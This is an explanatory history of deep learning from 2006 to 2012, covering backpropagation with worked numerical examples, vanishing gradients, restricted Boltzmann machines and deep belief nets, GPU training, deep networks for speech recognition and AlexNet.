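# Deep learning from 2006: Hinton's networks, GPUs and TPUs, Google's AutoML, and the automation of AI research

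## Neural networks, and why deep ones were hard to train before 2006

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns by adjusting a deep neural network, a network of simple numerical units arranged in several layers. Since 2006 three lines of work have advanced the field. Researchers, with Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto at the centre, found methods for training such networks. Chip designers provided the computing power, above all Nvidia with its graphics processing units (GPUs), originally made for drawing images, and Google with its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Other researchers wrote programs that make design choices a machine-learning engineer would otherwise make. This is called automated machine learning, or AutoML, a term already in use when Google adopted it for its own project in 2017. Agents built on language models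 now write and test machine-learning code, so whether AI can take over its own development, and how that would affect the pace of progress, has become a practical question.

### One step of learning, with numbers

A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, usually along with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve. The network learns the bias in the same way as the weights. For many years the usual curve was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any total x into a value between 0 and 1. Without the curve, a stack of layers could compute nothing more than a single layer could, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Units side by side form a layer, and each layer takes the outputs of the layer below as its inputs. Layers between the input and the output are called "hidden" because the data do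 not specify what their units should compute.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used half the squared difference between the actual and the desired output, summed over all outputs and examples. Gradient descent then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Backpropagation computes all these slopes in one forward and one backward pass.

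The smallest case is a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output unit, without biases. The input is 1, the weight into the hidden unit is 0.5, the weight into the output unit is 1.0, and the correct answer is 1. A unit's "error signal" is the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's total input.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit's output | sigmoid(0.5 × 1) | 0.622 |
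| Network's output | sigmoid(1.0 × 0.622) | 0.651 |
| Loss | ½ × (0.651 − 1)² | 0.061 |
| Error signal at output unit | (0.651 − 1) × 0.651 × (1 − 0.651) | −0.079 |
| Gradient for upper weight | −0.079 × 0.622 | −0.049 |
| Error signal at hidden unit | −0.079 × 1.0 × 0.622 × (1 − 0.622) | −0.019 |
| Gradient for lower weight | −0.019 × 1 | −0.019 |

Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 1, gradient descent moves the weights to 0.519 and 1.049. The network's output rises from 0.651 to 0.659 and the loss falls from 0.061 to 0.058. Training repeats this over many examples and many thousands of steps. The backward pass takes little computation because it calculates each layer's error signal directly from the signal of the layer above. Estimating the gradients by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take as many forward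 passes as there are weights.

Rumelhart and colleagues used two family trees of identical structure, one English and one Italian, to show what hidden units can learn. They trained a network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, each consisting of a person, a relationship and a second person, and it got the remaining four right. The hidden units were more informative than this small test. After training, one separated English from Italian people, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family, although the input did not explicitly include any of this information.

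The 1986 paper credits David Parker and Yann LeCun with independent variants of backpropagation, and Hinton's later lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, list several inventors in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the 1986 paper popularised the method and set off a new wave of enthusiasm for neural networks.

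### How depth weakens the error signal

The family-tree network had three hidden layers, so training a network with several layers was possible, but the table already shows the difficulty. The error signal has a size of 0.079 at the output unit and 0.019 one layer further down, less than a quarter as much. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of the sigmoid. That slope equals y(1 − y), where y is the unit's output, and it peaks at 0.25 when y is 0.5. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) lists this repeated multiplication by small numbers among the things that held back multi-layer networks for some time. In a chain with weights of 1, ten layers shrink the signal to at most 0.25 to the tenth power, or about one millionth, of its original size, so the layers nearest the input hardly change. A larger step size doesn't help, because it enlarges the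 changes in all layers equally.

Larger weights do not reliably prevent the error signal from shrinking. A weight of 4 would exactly cancel the loss where the sigmoid is steepest, but large weights also produce large totals. The sigmoid is nearly flat for large positive or negative totals, as plots in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) show. A unit in this flat region is "saturated" and passes almost no error signal down. Where the weights are large and the units do not saturate, the signal instead grows from layer to layer and learning becomes unstable.

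Experiments had indicated by the late 1980s that deep networks were hard to train, and Sepp Hochreiter formally identified the cause in 1991, according to the survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). The problem was worst in recurrent networks, which feed their own outputs back in at the next time step and so behave like very deep networks. In these networks, according to Hochreiter (1997), error signals tend to blow up or vanish, depending exponentially on the size of the weights. The survey also lists partial remedies from before 2006, including a 1991 recurrent system that was first trained on unlabelled data. Hinton's group made another form of this idea famous fifteen years later.

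Random starting weights made matters worse. Some randomness is necessary, because units in a layer that start out identical would receive identical corrections and stay identical. For a long time, researchers relied on rules of thumb to decide how large the random numbers should be. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, analyzed one common rule, which draws each weight from the range ±1/√n, where n is the number of units in the layer below. Even for units whose slope is 1, four times the sigmoid's maximum, this rule cuts the variance of the error signal to a third at every layer. Over ten layers, the signal's typical size falls to about 1/240 of its original value before any learning has taken place.

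But their experiments showed that vanishing error signals are only part of the explanation. The gradient for a weight is the product of the error signal above it and the output of the unit below it. In networks with a symmetric S-shaped curve, the error signals shrank toward the lower layers and the outputs shrank toward the upper ones, so the weight gradients were roughly equal in size across all layers at the start of training. The decline in the error signals also reversed soon after training began.

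Glorot and Bengio found a more persistent failure with sigmoid units. They trained networks with 1,000 units per hidden layer to recognise simple shapes in small synthetic images, and very early in training the outputs of the top hidden layer dropped to 0. They hypothesised that because lower layers with random weights provide nothing useful at first, the output layer does better by ignoring them and relying on its biases, so gradient descent pushes the top hidden layer's outputs towards 0. A sigmoid's curve is flat there, so the error signal that could have improved the lower layers no longer reaches them. A network with four hidden layers recovered after about 100 passes through the data, but one with five never did.

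Labelled data, meaning examples with the correct answer attached, was also scarce. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights, while MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that much of the field used as a benchmark, has only 60,000 training images. With so few examples per weight, a network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still do badly on new cases. In his slides, Hinton gave four reasons why backpropagation had disappointed: labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, the starting weights were badly chosen, and the curve was of the wrong type. In an earlier lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation* (2012), he had described datasets as hundreds of times too small and computers as thousands of times too slow. These are round numbers, not measurements, but he listed data and computing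 power before any flaw in the algorithm.

### What a layer costs to compute

Computing power matters because nearly all the work in a neural network is computing weighted sums. A layer with m inputs and n outputs computes n of them, each taking m multiplications and about as many additions. The layer therefore needs about 2mn floating-point operations (FLOP) per example. Applying the sigmoid adds only n further steps. For a batch of examples, the sums can be computed by multiplying two matrices, one holding the examples and the other the weights.

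The sums within a layer do not depend on one another, so a machine with enough arithmetic units can do them all at once, though it must compute the layers in order. Rumelhart and colleagues noted in 1986 that gradient descent could run "by local computations in parallel hardware", but the ordinary processors of the time did these sums largely one after another. A chip that multiplies matrices quickly speeds up almost everything a neural network does, which is why GPUs later mattered so much.

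Training needs more computation and memory from such a chip than inference does. Training sets the weights, and inference then runs the model on new inputs with those weights fixed. Inference needs only the forward pass. Training adds the backward pass, which for a layer in the middle of the network requires two more products of the same size, one to pass the error signal to the layer below and one to compute the gradients. Training such a layer therefore takes roughly 6mn FLOP per example instead of 2mn. Training also has to keep every unit's output in memory until the backward pass has used it.

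One of the 1,000-by-1,000 layers in Glorot and Bengio's networks needs about two million FLOP to process an image and six million to learn from it. They tuned their networks on runs of five million updates with ten images each, so each run took about 300 trillion FLOP for that layer alone. Inference takes very little compute by comparison, at least until a great many people use the model.

### The field in 2005

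Most machine-learning researchers had by then moved on from neural networks. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) reports that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading conference of the field, pointed out that having "neural networks" in a paper's title was negatively correlated with acceptance, while having "support vector machines" was positively correlated. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, measuring similarity between examples with a formula the user picks in advance. Its training problem has a single best solution, so two people with the same data and settings get the same result. Hinton said in his 2012 lecture that support vector machines were popular because people thought they required less expertise, gave repeatable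 results and had better theory.

Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2006), in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, write that researchers had generally found deep networks to perform no better, and often worse, than networks with one or two hidden layers. They add that this negative finding had seldom been published. In their own test on MNIST, networks trained from random weights misclassified 2.4% of the test images with three hidden layers and 1.9% with one.

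Both networks had learned the training images almost perfectly, which seems odd if the trouble lay in training. Bengio and colleagues suspected that the top layers had memorised the answers from the scrambled version of the image that the untrained lower layers passed up. To check, they cut the top hidden layer to 20 units, too few for memorising. The deep network's error on the training images rose from 0.004% to 0.59%, which supports their suspicion that the lower layers had not learned much.

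There was still a theoretical case for persisting with deep networks. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the parity function, which is 1 when a string of d binary digits contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. A support vector machine with the common Gaussian similarity formula needs on the order of 2^d examples and parameters. A network with one hidden layer needs on the order of d², and a network whose depth grows with the logarithm of d needs only on the order of d. Parity is an artificial example and does not prove that recognising speech or objects has the same structure, but it shows that a shallow method can be extremely inefficient on a problem that a deep network can represent compactly, provided the deep network can be trained.

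One type of deep network, the convolutional network, had worked since LeCun and colleagues trained it with backpropagation in 1989. Each unit in its first layer is connected only to a small window of the image. All units of the same type share one set of weights, so the network applies the same feature detector, such as an edge detector, at every position. Further layers combine these features at coarser resolution. This design builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, which a fully connected network lacks. Simard and colleagues note that if the pixels of all images were shuffled in the same way, a fully connected network retrained on them would give identical results.

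The first layer in their network applies five detectors, each with a 5-by-5 window, to an image of 29 by 29 pixels and produces 845 outputs. It needs 125 weights, not counting biases. Full connections between the same pixels and outputs would need about 710,000 weights and more than thirty times the arithmetic. Convolution thus eased the shortages of both data and computing power. An article in Communications of the ACM attributes the success of these networks in an era of weak computers to their small windows.

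Simard and colleagues' convolutional network reached an error of 0.4% on MNIST, the best result known to them, against 0.6% for the best support vector machine in their comparison. Part of the improvement came from adding elastically distorted copies of the digits to the training set, which made training longer but did not change the computation needed for inference. With the simpler distortions used for the support vector machine, their network also had an error of 0.6%. Convolutional networks nevertheless remained unpopular with engineers, who found them complicated to program, and training neural networks in general had a reputation for requiring "arcane black magic".

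## Hinton's layer-by-layer pretraining, 2006 to 2009

In 2006 Hinton's group published a way to give a deep network better starting weights than random ones. In the first stage, called pretraining, the network learns the structure of its inputs one layer at a time, without labels. It then learns the task. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) argue that a network can learn more from each example by modelling the image than by predicting its label. A label constrains the weights only by the number of bits needed to specify it, which is about 3.3 for one of ten digits. A model of the image is constrained by all 784 pixels, so it can learn many more weights before it starts to memorise its examples.

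### The restricted Boltzmann machine

The building block is the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). It has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units, which learn to detect features in the data. Every unit is either on (1) or off (0). Each visible unit connects to each hidden unit, with the same weight in both directions. The machine is "restricted" because units within a layer are not connected to each other.

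Every combined state of the visible units v and the hidden units h has an energy:

E(v, h) = −Σ bᵢvᵢ − Σ cⱼhⱼ − Σ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j, and bᵢ and cⱼ are their biases. A positive weight lowers the energy when both of its units are on. The probability of a state is e^(−E)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all states, so states with lower energy are more likely. The probability of an image is the sum of the probabilities of all states whose visible units match the image.

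A restricted Boltzmann machine with two pixels, one hidden unit, no biases, and weights of 1.0 and 0.5 has eight states, and its partition function Z is 13.85.

| Pixels | e^(−E), hidden unit off | e^(−E), hidden unit on | Probability of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.144 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.268 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1.649 | 0.191 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 4.482 | 0.396 |

Training should raise the probability of the images in the training set. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the probability of other images has to fall.

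### Contrastive divergence

The exact gradient for a weight is how often its two units are on together when the visible units hold training data, minus how often they are on together when the machine runs freely and produces its own images. The second term takes much more computation. There are 2^784 possible black-and-white images of 784 pixels, far too many to sum over, and the alternative is to resample the two layers in turn, many times, until the distribution of samples stops changing.

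Contrastive divergence, which Hinton had introduced in 2002, cuts this short, typically after a single round. The machine makes one reconstruction of the training image, and the reconstruction stands in for the freely produced images:

change in wᵢⱼ = ε × (⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ for the data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ for the reconstruction)

The angle brackets denote an average, and ε is the step size. Units in the same layer are not connected, so each one can be sampled separately once the other layer's state is fixed. A unit turns on with a probability equal to the sigmoid of its bias plus the sum of its weighted inputs. With a training image whose pixels are 1 and 0, and a step size of 0.1, one update of the small machine above might run as follows.

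| Step | Calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the hidden unit | sigmoid(1.0 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.731 | on |
| Reconstruct the first pixel | sigmoid(1.0) = 0.731 | 1 |
| Reconstruct the second pixel | sigmoid(0.5) = 0.622 | 1 |
| Sample the hidden unit again | sigmoid(1.0 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.818 | on |
| Change the first weight | 0.1 × (1 × 1 − 1 × 1) | 0 |
| Change the second weight | 0.1 × (0 × 1 − 1 × 1) | −0.1 |

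The second weight drops to 0.4. The probability of the training image rises from 0.268 to 0.280, and the probability of the faulty reconstruction 1, 1 falls from 0.396 to 0.381.

A single random draw is noisy, which is one reason to average over many examples. In *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006) updated the weights after every 100 examples. Averaged over all possible draws, the rule in this example moves the two weights by +0.207 and −0.445 times the step size, while the exact gradient would give +0.211 and −0.443. The match may not be this close in a large machine. Hinton and his co-authors acknowledged that the rule does not follow the gradient exactly and justified it by its speed and results.

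### From one machine to a deep belief net

Contrastive divergence fails when applied to a whole deep network, because the layers take too long to settle. Hinton and colleagues therefore trained one RBM on the images and froze its weights. They passed every training image through it and used the activities of its hidden units as data for a second RBM, whose hidden units supplied the data for a third. They called the stack a deep belief net. Its top two layers remain an RBM, with connections in both directions. The layers below turn the state of that RBM into an image, one layer at a time.

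The lower layer learns before the upper ones exist, and nothing described so far ensures that adding a layer improves the whole model. The paper addresses this problem using what it calls complementary priors.

They solve the problem of "explaining away". Suppose a house can jump because of an earthquake or because a truck hit it, and each is about 22,000 times more likely to be absent than present. The two causes are independent, but once the house has jumped, evidence for the earthquake is evidence against the truck, since one cause is enough to explain the jump. Similarly, the states of the hidden units that generate an image depend on each other once the image is given, and with hundreds of units it becomes impractical to work out which were on.

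A complementary prior is a set of expectations about the hidden units that comes from the layers above and has exactly the opposite correlations. The two sets of correlations cancel out, so each hidden unit can again be inferred separately. Hinton and colleagues showed that an infinitely deep stack of layers that all share the same weights has such priors and is mathematically equivalent to a single RBM. Training an RBM thus amounts to training the bottom layer of a very deep network on the assumption that all higher layers use the same weights. Training the next RBM drops that assumption for the higher layers and lets them fit the data better.

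Hinton and colleagues derived a limited guarantee from this. The theory gives a lower bound on the log-probability of the training data under the model, and adding a layer never reduces this bound if the layers are the same size, the new layer starts with the weights of the one below, and training follows the exact gradient. The digit network had layers of different sizes and was trained with contrastive divergence, which does not follow the exact gradient, so the theory motivated the method but its guarantee did not apply to that network.

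The last step was to fine-tune all layers together, because weights learned early no longer fit those learned later. Hinton and colleagues used an "up-down" algorithm for this instead of backpropagation. It gives the lower layers separate upward and downward weights. On the way up, an image sets the hidden states, and the algorithm adjusts the downward weights to reproduce each layer from the one above. On the way down, the top RBM generates an image, and the algorithm adjusts the upward weights to recover the hidden states that produced it.

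### The handwritten-digit result

The network for MNIST took 784 pixels as input and had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, with ten label units attached to the top layer. It had about 1.7 million weights. Layer-by-layer training took a few hours per layer on a 3 GHz processor and gave an error of 2.49% on the test images. Fine-tuning reduced this to 1.25%. The whole process took about a week.

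| Method, without information about pixel positions | Test error |
|---|---|
| Deep belief net | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| Backpropagation, hidden layers of 500 and 300 units | 1.51% |
| Backpropagation, one hidden layer of 800 units | 1.53% |
| Backpropagation, hidden layers of 500 and 150 units | 2.95% |
| Nearest neighbour, best version | 2.8% |

The network misclassified 15 fewer of the 10,000 test images than the support vector machine did. When Hinton and colleagues trained the finished network for another six weeks, its error fluctuated between 1.12% and 1.31%, so its small lead was probably not just the result of stopping at a lucky moment. The network led only among methods that ignore which pixels are neighbours. The same table lists a convolutional network, which does use that information, with an error of 0.95% on the ordinary images.

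Because the deep belief net models images and labels together, it can also run in reverse. When the label unit for a digit is fixed, the network produces new images of that digit, which show what it has learned. Hinton and colleagues estimated that the network had about as many parameters as 0.002 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex and suggested that matching human shape recognition might take a much bigger network.

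### Compressing data with autoencoders

In their *Science* paper of 28 July 2006, Hinton and Salakhutdinov applied the method to a task without labels, training an autoencoder. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input through a narrow middle layer, whose few numbers serve as a compressed code. They trained a stack of RBMs with ever smaller layers and then "unrolled" it, using the stack as the encoder and a mirror image with the same weights as the decoder. They then fine-tuned the whole network with ordinary backpropagation.

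For synthetic images of curves, the encoder had layers of 784, 400, 200, 100, 50, 25 and 6 units. Six numbers determine each curve, and the network's six-number code allowed almost perfect reconstruction, with an average squared error of 1.44 per image. Principal components analysis, the standard method, can only combine pixels linearly and had an error of 5.90 even with 18 numbers. For handwritten digits and codes of 30 numbers, the network's error was 3.00, compared with 13.87 for principal components analysis. For patches of face photographs, the gap was proportionally much smaller, at 126 against 135.

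The comparison with random starting weights mattered more for deep learning, because without pretraining the deep autoencoder for images of curves only ever output the average of its training images, however long it trained. An autoencoder with a single hidden layer between the data and the code could learn without pretraining, but much more slowly than with it. Hinton and Salakhutdinov wrote that researchers had known since the 1980s that deep autoencoders would work given fast enough computers, enough data and good enough starting weights, and that all three conditions now held.

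They also returned to digit recognition, where they pretrained a network of the same shape as the deep belief net and then fine-tuned it with backpropagation. Its error was 1.2%. Pretraining could therefore be used just to set the starting weights of an ordinary neural network, and most later work used it this way.

### Why it helped

The backpropagation networks in the 2006 table had at most two hidden layers, so the results could not separate the benefit of pretraining from that of depth. Later that year, Bengio and colleagues compared networks with three hidden layers, trained with and without pretraining. Pretraining halved the error on MNIST from 2.4% to 1.2%.

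They also tried other kinds of pretraining. Replacing each RBM with a small autoencoder gave an error of 1.4%, so the method did not require Boltzmann machines. Training each layer in turn to predict the labels gave an error of 2.0%. They suggested that a layer trained this way discards information that it cannot use alone but later layers could.

Pretraining without labels helps only if the structure of the inputs is related to the answer. Images of a 3 resemble each other, so learning to model the images also helps to classify them. Such a relationship is less likely in financial data. In predicting returns on cotton futures, a deep network without pretraining had an error of 43.0%, and a standard deep belief net had an error of 45.0%. Input units suited to continuous values reduced the error to 35.8%, and also using the target while pretraining the first layer reduced it further to 31.4%.

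It was harder to establish how pretraining helped. Bengio and colleagues thought it mainly made optimisation easier, letting gradient descent reach a lower error on the training data. Their evidence was the test with only 20 units in the top hidden layer, in which a pretrained network still fitted the training images perfectly but one trained from random weights did not.

Four years later, Bengio's own group reached a different conclusion. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, repeated the 20-unit test without the early stopping used in the original experiment. This time the pretrained network had the higher training error but still did better on new images. This is typical of regularisation, which is anything that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Pretraining also helped networks with large layers, which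 are most prone to memorising, and harmed those with very small ones, which again suggested regularisation.

They also tested the simplest explanation, that pretraining just produces weights of a better size, by drawing random weights with the same distribution of sizes as pretrained ones. In networks with two hidden layers, these weights gave an error of 1.69%, compared with 1.77% for the usual random weights and 1.37% for real pretraining, so the benefit came mostly from how the weights fitted together.

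But regularisation could not fully explain the benefit of pretraining either. Regularisation normally helps less as the training set grows, because a network can't memorise an endless supply of examples. When Erhan and colleagues trained on up to 10 million distorted digits, the advantage of pretraining did not shrink. A pretrained network with one hidden layer even had a lower error on its training examples, as the optimisation account would lead us to expect.

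They proposed that the two effects have a common cause. Weights grow during training, and once they are large, gradient descent rarely leaves the region it is in. Early training therefore has a lasting influence, and pretraining ensures that the network learns the structure of the inputs first. This fits their finding that supervised training barely changed the first layer of a pretrained network, even after 7.5 million updates. Their explanation remains a hypothesis, tested on digits and simple shapes, and they conceded that other data might lead to other conclusions.

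### Why most supervised training dropped it

If the starting point was what mattered, a cheaper way to find a good one would do. Glorot and Bengio derived one in 2010 from two requirements. For the outputs to keep the same variance from layer to layer on the way up, the variance of the weights has to be 1 divided by the number of units in the layer below. For the error signals to keep theirs on the way down, it has to be 1 divided by the number of units in the layer above. Both can hold exactly only if the layers are equally large, so Glorot and Bengio settled on a compromise:

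variance of the weights = 2 / (units below + units above)

This means drawing each weight at random from the range ±√6/√(units below + units above). Between two layers of 1,000 units the range is ±0.055, while the older rule gave ±0.032. The change adds no computation and, according to Glorot and Bengio, makes training converge substantially faster. The derivation assumes a curve that is symmetric around zero and has a slope of 1 there, so the new range did not solve the saturation that Glorot and Bengio found in randomly initialised sigmoid networks. Pretrained sigmoid networks had avoided this saturation, and giving up the sigmoid removed this reason for pretraining.

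The rectified linear unit, which outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, prevailed as the replacement. Its slope is exactly 1 for any positive total, however large, so the error signal passes through undiminished. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, found that on supervised tasks with large labelled datasets, deep networks of these units reached their best performance without any pretraining. Pretraining could still help when most of the data had no labels.

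In their experiment with 10 million digits, Erhan and colleagues drew the random weights from the older, narrower range. The result shows that more data alone did not make up for a poor start, but it does not show that pretraining would keep its advantage over a network with better starting weights and rectified units. Larger labelled datasets and faster chips removed the remaining need for pretraining. Dan Cireşan's digit networks of 2010 and AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, were trained from random weights with backpropagation alone.

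RBMs and contrastive divergence were thus used directly in mainstream deep learning for only a few years. The 2006 papers had a longer effect on what researchers were willing to try. They showed that a deep network could outperform a shallow one on a standard benchmark. Attempts to explain this success led Bengio's group to find faults in ordinary training, which it then helped to fix. Autoencoders also remained in use, without RBM pretraining.

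The word "pretraining" also survived, but it now refers to a different procedure. A language model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next piece of text. Backpropagation adjusts all its layers at once, without Boltzmann machines or a layer-by-layer stage. As in the 2006 method, the model first learns from plentiful unlabelled data, and further training then adapts it to particular uses. The first step provided only starting weights for the digit classifier of 2006, but it gives a language model most of the general knowledge on which every later use depends.

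## Graphics processors and the breakthroughs in speech and image recognition, 2009 to 2012

Hinton's digit network of 2006 had about 1.7 million weights and took a week to train on an ordinary processor. Over the next six years researchers moved training to graphics cards made for video games, which made networks with tens of millions of weights practical. In speech and image recognition, such networks outperformed methods that specialists had been refining for decades.

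### How a GPU differs from a CPU

A computer's central processing unit (CPU) has a few powerful cores and runs one long sequence of instructions quickly. To help it do this, much of the chip stores recently used data for fast access and works out which instruction comes next. A GPU devotes far more of its transistors to arithmetic. The Nvidia GeForce GTX 280, a card for home computers, had 240 simple cores in 30 groups of eight, according to *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009). It was faster than a CPU only on problems that split into thousands of small, similar calculations. Drawing a picture is one such problem, because the colour of one pixel rarely depends on the colour of another.

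Until 2007, anyone who wanted to use a GPU for something other than graphics had to write the calculation as a series of drawing operations. A few researchers ran small neural networks this way in 2005, with modest gains in speed (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*). In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language similar to C. The programmer writes a kernel, a small program for one calculation, and the GPU runs thousands of copies of it on different pieces of the data. These copies, called threads, are grouped into blocks. The threads in a block run on the same group of cores, can wait for one another, and share 16 kilobytes of very fast memory.

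Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network, suits this arrangement well. The product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices has a million entries, which the GPU can compute in any order or all at once. This takes about two billion FLOP but only two million input numbers, each used in a thousand multiplications. The reuse matters because memory is slower than arithmetic. The GTX 280 could read about 100 gigabytes per second from its main memory, or 25 billion four-byte numbers. Its 240 cores each ran at about 1.3 billion steps per second, so if every step had required two new numbers, the cores would have needed about 25 times more than the memory could supply. To avoid this, a block of threads can copy a 16-by-16 tile of each matrix into its fast memory and do 4,096 multiplications with those 512 numbers before fetching the next pair of tiles.

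The connection between the card and the rest of the computer is slower still, so Raina and colleagues kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches. The network therefore had to fit in the card's memory, which was one gigabyte.

### Larger networks, then plain backpropagation

Raina and colleagues used the card to train restricted Boltzmann machines, the building blocks of Hinton's deep belief nets, and compared it with a dual-core CPU running highly optimised matrix software. For a small machine with 576 visible and 1,024 hidden units, the GPU was 13 times faster. For one with 45 million weights, it was 73 times faster, processing a million examples in 29 minutes while the CPU took almost 35 hours. Large matrices gave the GPU enough independent work to continue computing while some of its threads waited for memory.

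They also trained a deep belief net with four hidden layers and 96 million weights in about a day instead of several weeks. Earlier published deep belief nets had one to four million weights. Each hidden unit in this network was connected to only a patch of the image, so the calculation split into many small matrices, and the speed-up in comparable networks was only about tenfold. The experiments measured speed and did not test whether the larger networks were better at recognition.

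A year later Cireşan and colleagues, at the Swiss institute IDSIA, asked whether deep networks needed pretraining or just more training time. They trained ordinary fully connected networks with backpropagation from random weights on a GTX 280 GPU, which ran the forward and backward passes 40 times faster than a CPU. Before every pass through the MNIST digits, they applied new deformations to all 60,000 training images, combining rotation or shearing with scaling and elastic distortion, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12.11 million weights, and took 114.5 hours to train, which would have been more than six months at the CPU's speed. It misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test images, an error of 0.35%.

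The best earlier error rates were 0.39% and 0.40%, both from convolutional networks. Cireşan and colleagues call their improvement significant, but a lead of four images out of 10,000 could easily be chance. It is more interesting that they used neither convolution nor pretraining. A network with nine hidden layers also trained successfully, reaching 0.44%.

The Swiss team's settings help explain why the error signal didn't vanish. They used an S-shaped curve with a slope of about 1.14 at zero, much steeper than the sigmoid, and drew the starting weights from the range ±0.05, close to what Glorot and Bengio's formula gives for layers of 1,000 units. With these settings, the variance of the error signal changes by less than a tenth per layer at the start of training. The suitable size of the starting weights therefore helped the network learn, along with the long training that the GPU made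 practical.

### Speech recognition

A speech recogniser of the 2000s cut a recording into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds. A hidden Markov model represented each speech sound, or phone, as a short sequence of states and gave the probability of moving from one state to the next. An acoustic model, usually a Gaussian mixture model, estimated how well each frame fitted each state. A Gaussian mixture model describes the frames belonging to a state as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The recogniser then searched for the sequence of states that best explained the whole recording.

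In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (2009), Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton replaced only the acoustic model. Their network took 11 neighbouring frames of 39 numbers each and produced a probability for each of 183 states, three for each of 61 phones. They pretrained it as a deep belief net and then fine-tuned it with backpropagation. On an Nvidia GPU, one pass through the training data took about 5 minutes in pretraining and 13 in fine-tuning.

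They tested it on TIMIT, a small standard collection of recorded sentences, and got 23.0% of the phones wrong. The best earlier method in their comparison got 24.4% wrong. The 23.0% figure slightly understates the method's error, because it comes from the variant that did best on the test recordings. Two other variants had done equally well on the separate recordings used for tuning, and their test errors were 23.4% and 23.7%, still lower than those of the older methods.

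Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, concede that the early network was only slightly better than the best existing system. But researchers at Microsoft found that the two systems made very different mistakes, which encouraged them to continue working on neural networks.

Recognizing speech with a large vocabulary was a harder test. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012), Hinton, Deng and colleagues pooled results from groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. The table gives the percentage of words each system got wrong, or of sentences in the case of Bing voice search.

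| Task | Hours of training data | Deep network | Gaussian mixture, same data | Gaussian mixture, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard telephone calls, test set 1 | 309 | 18.5 | 27.4 | 18.6 (2,000 hours) |
| Switchboard telephone calls, test set 2 | 309 | 16.1 | 23.6 | 17.1 (2,000 hours) |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 17.5 | 18.8 | – |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 30.4 | 36.2 | – |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 12.3 | – | 16.0 (far more than 5,870 hours) |
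| YouTube | 1,400 | 47.6 | 52.3 | – |

On Switchboard, the deep network cut errors by about a third and matched an older system trained on more than six times as much data. On broadcast news, it cut errors by only 7%.

Most of the gain in the Switchboard experiments came from adding layers. On the second test set, the Gaussian mixture had an error of 23.6% and a neural network with a single hidden layer had an error of 22.4%. A network with seven hidden layers and about the same number of weights as the single-layer network, 45 million, had an error of 17.1%. Pretraining contributed less than one percentage point. Extra labelled data helped much more than extra unlabelled data. In the Bing task, adding unlabelled speech for pretraining raised the share of correct sentences from 69.6% to 69.8%, while adding the same amount of labelled speech raised it to 71.7%.

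The new networks needed a lot of computation because they used almost all their weights for every frame. One second of speech took 1.6 seconds to process, too slow for a live service. Hinton and colleagues report that rounding the weights to 8 bits and using the CPU's fast instructions for whole-number arithmetic cut the time to 0.21 seconds with no loss of accuracy. A GPU took 0.066 seconds.

### Inside AlexNet

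Speech researchers had replaced only one component of an existing system, but in image recognition a single network took over the whole task, from raw pixels to the name of the object. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described this network, now known as AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it on part of ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million web photographs labelled by paid workers. The annual ImageNet competition used about 1.2 million of these for training, in 1,000 categories. Its main measure was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right category is not among the program's five best guesses.

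AlexNet's top-5 error in the 2012 competition was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the full ImageNet collection. A single network of the kind the paper describes had an error of 18.2% on the competition's validation images, so one network would have won by a wide margin.

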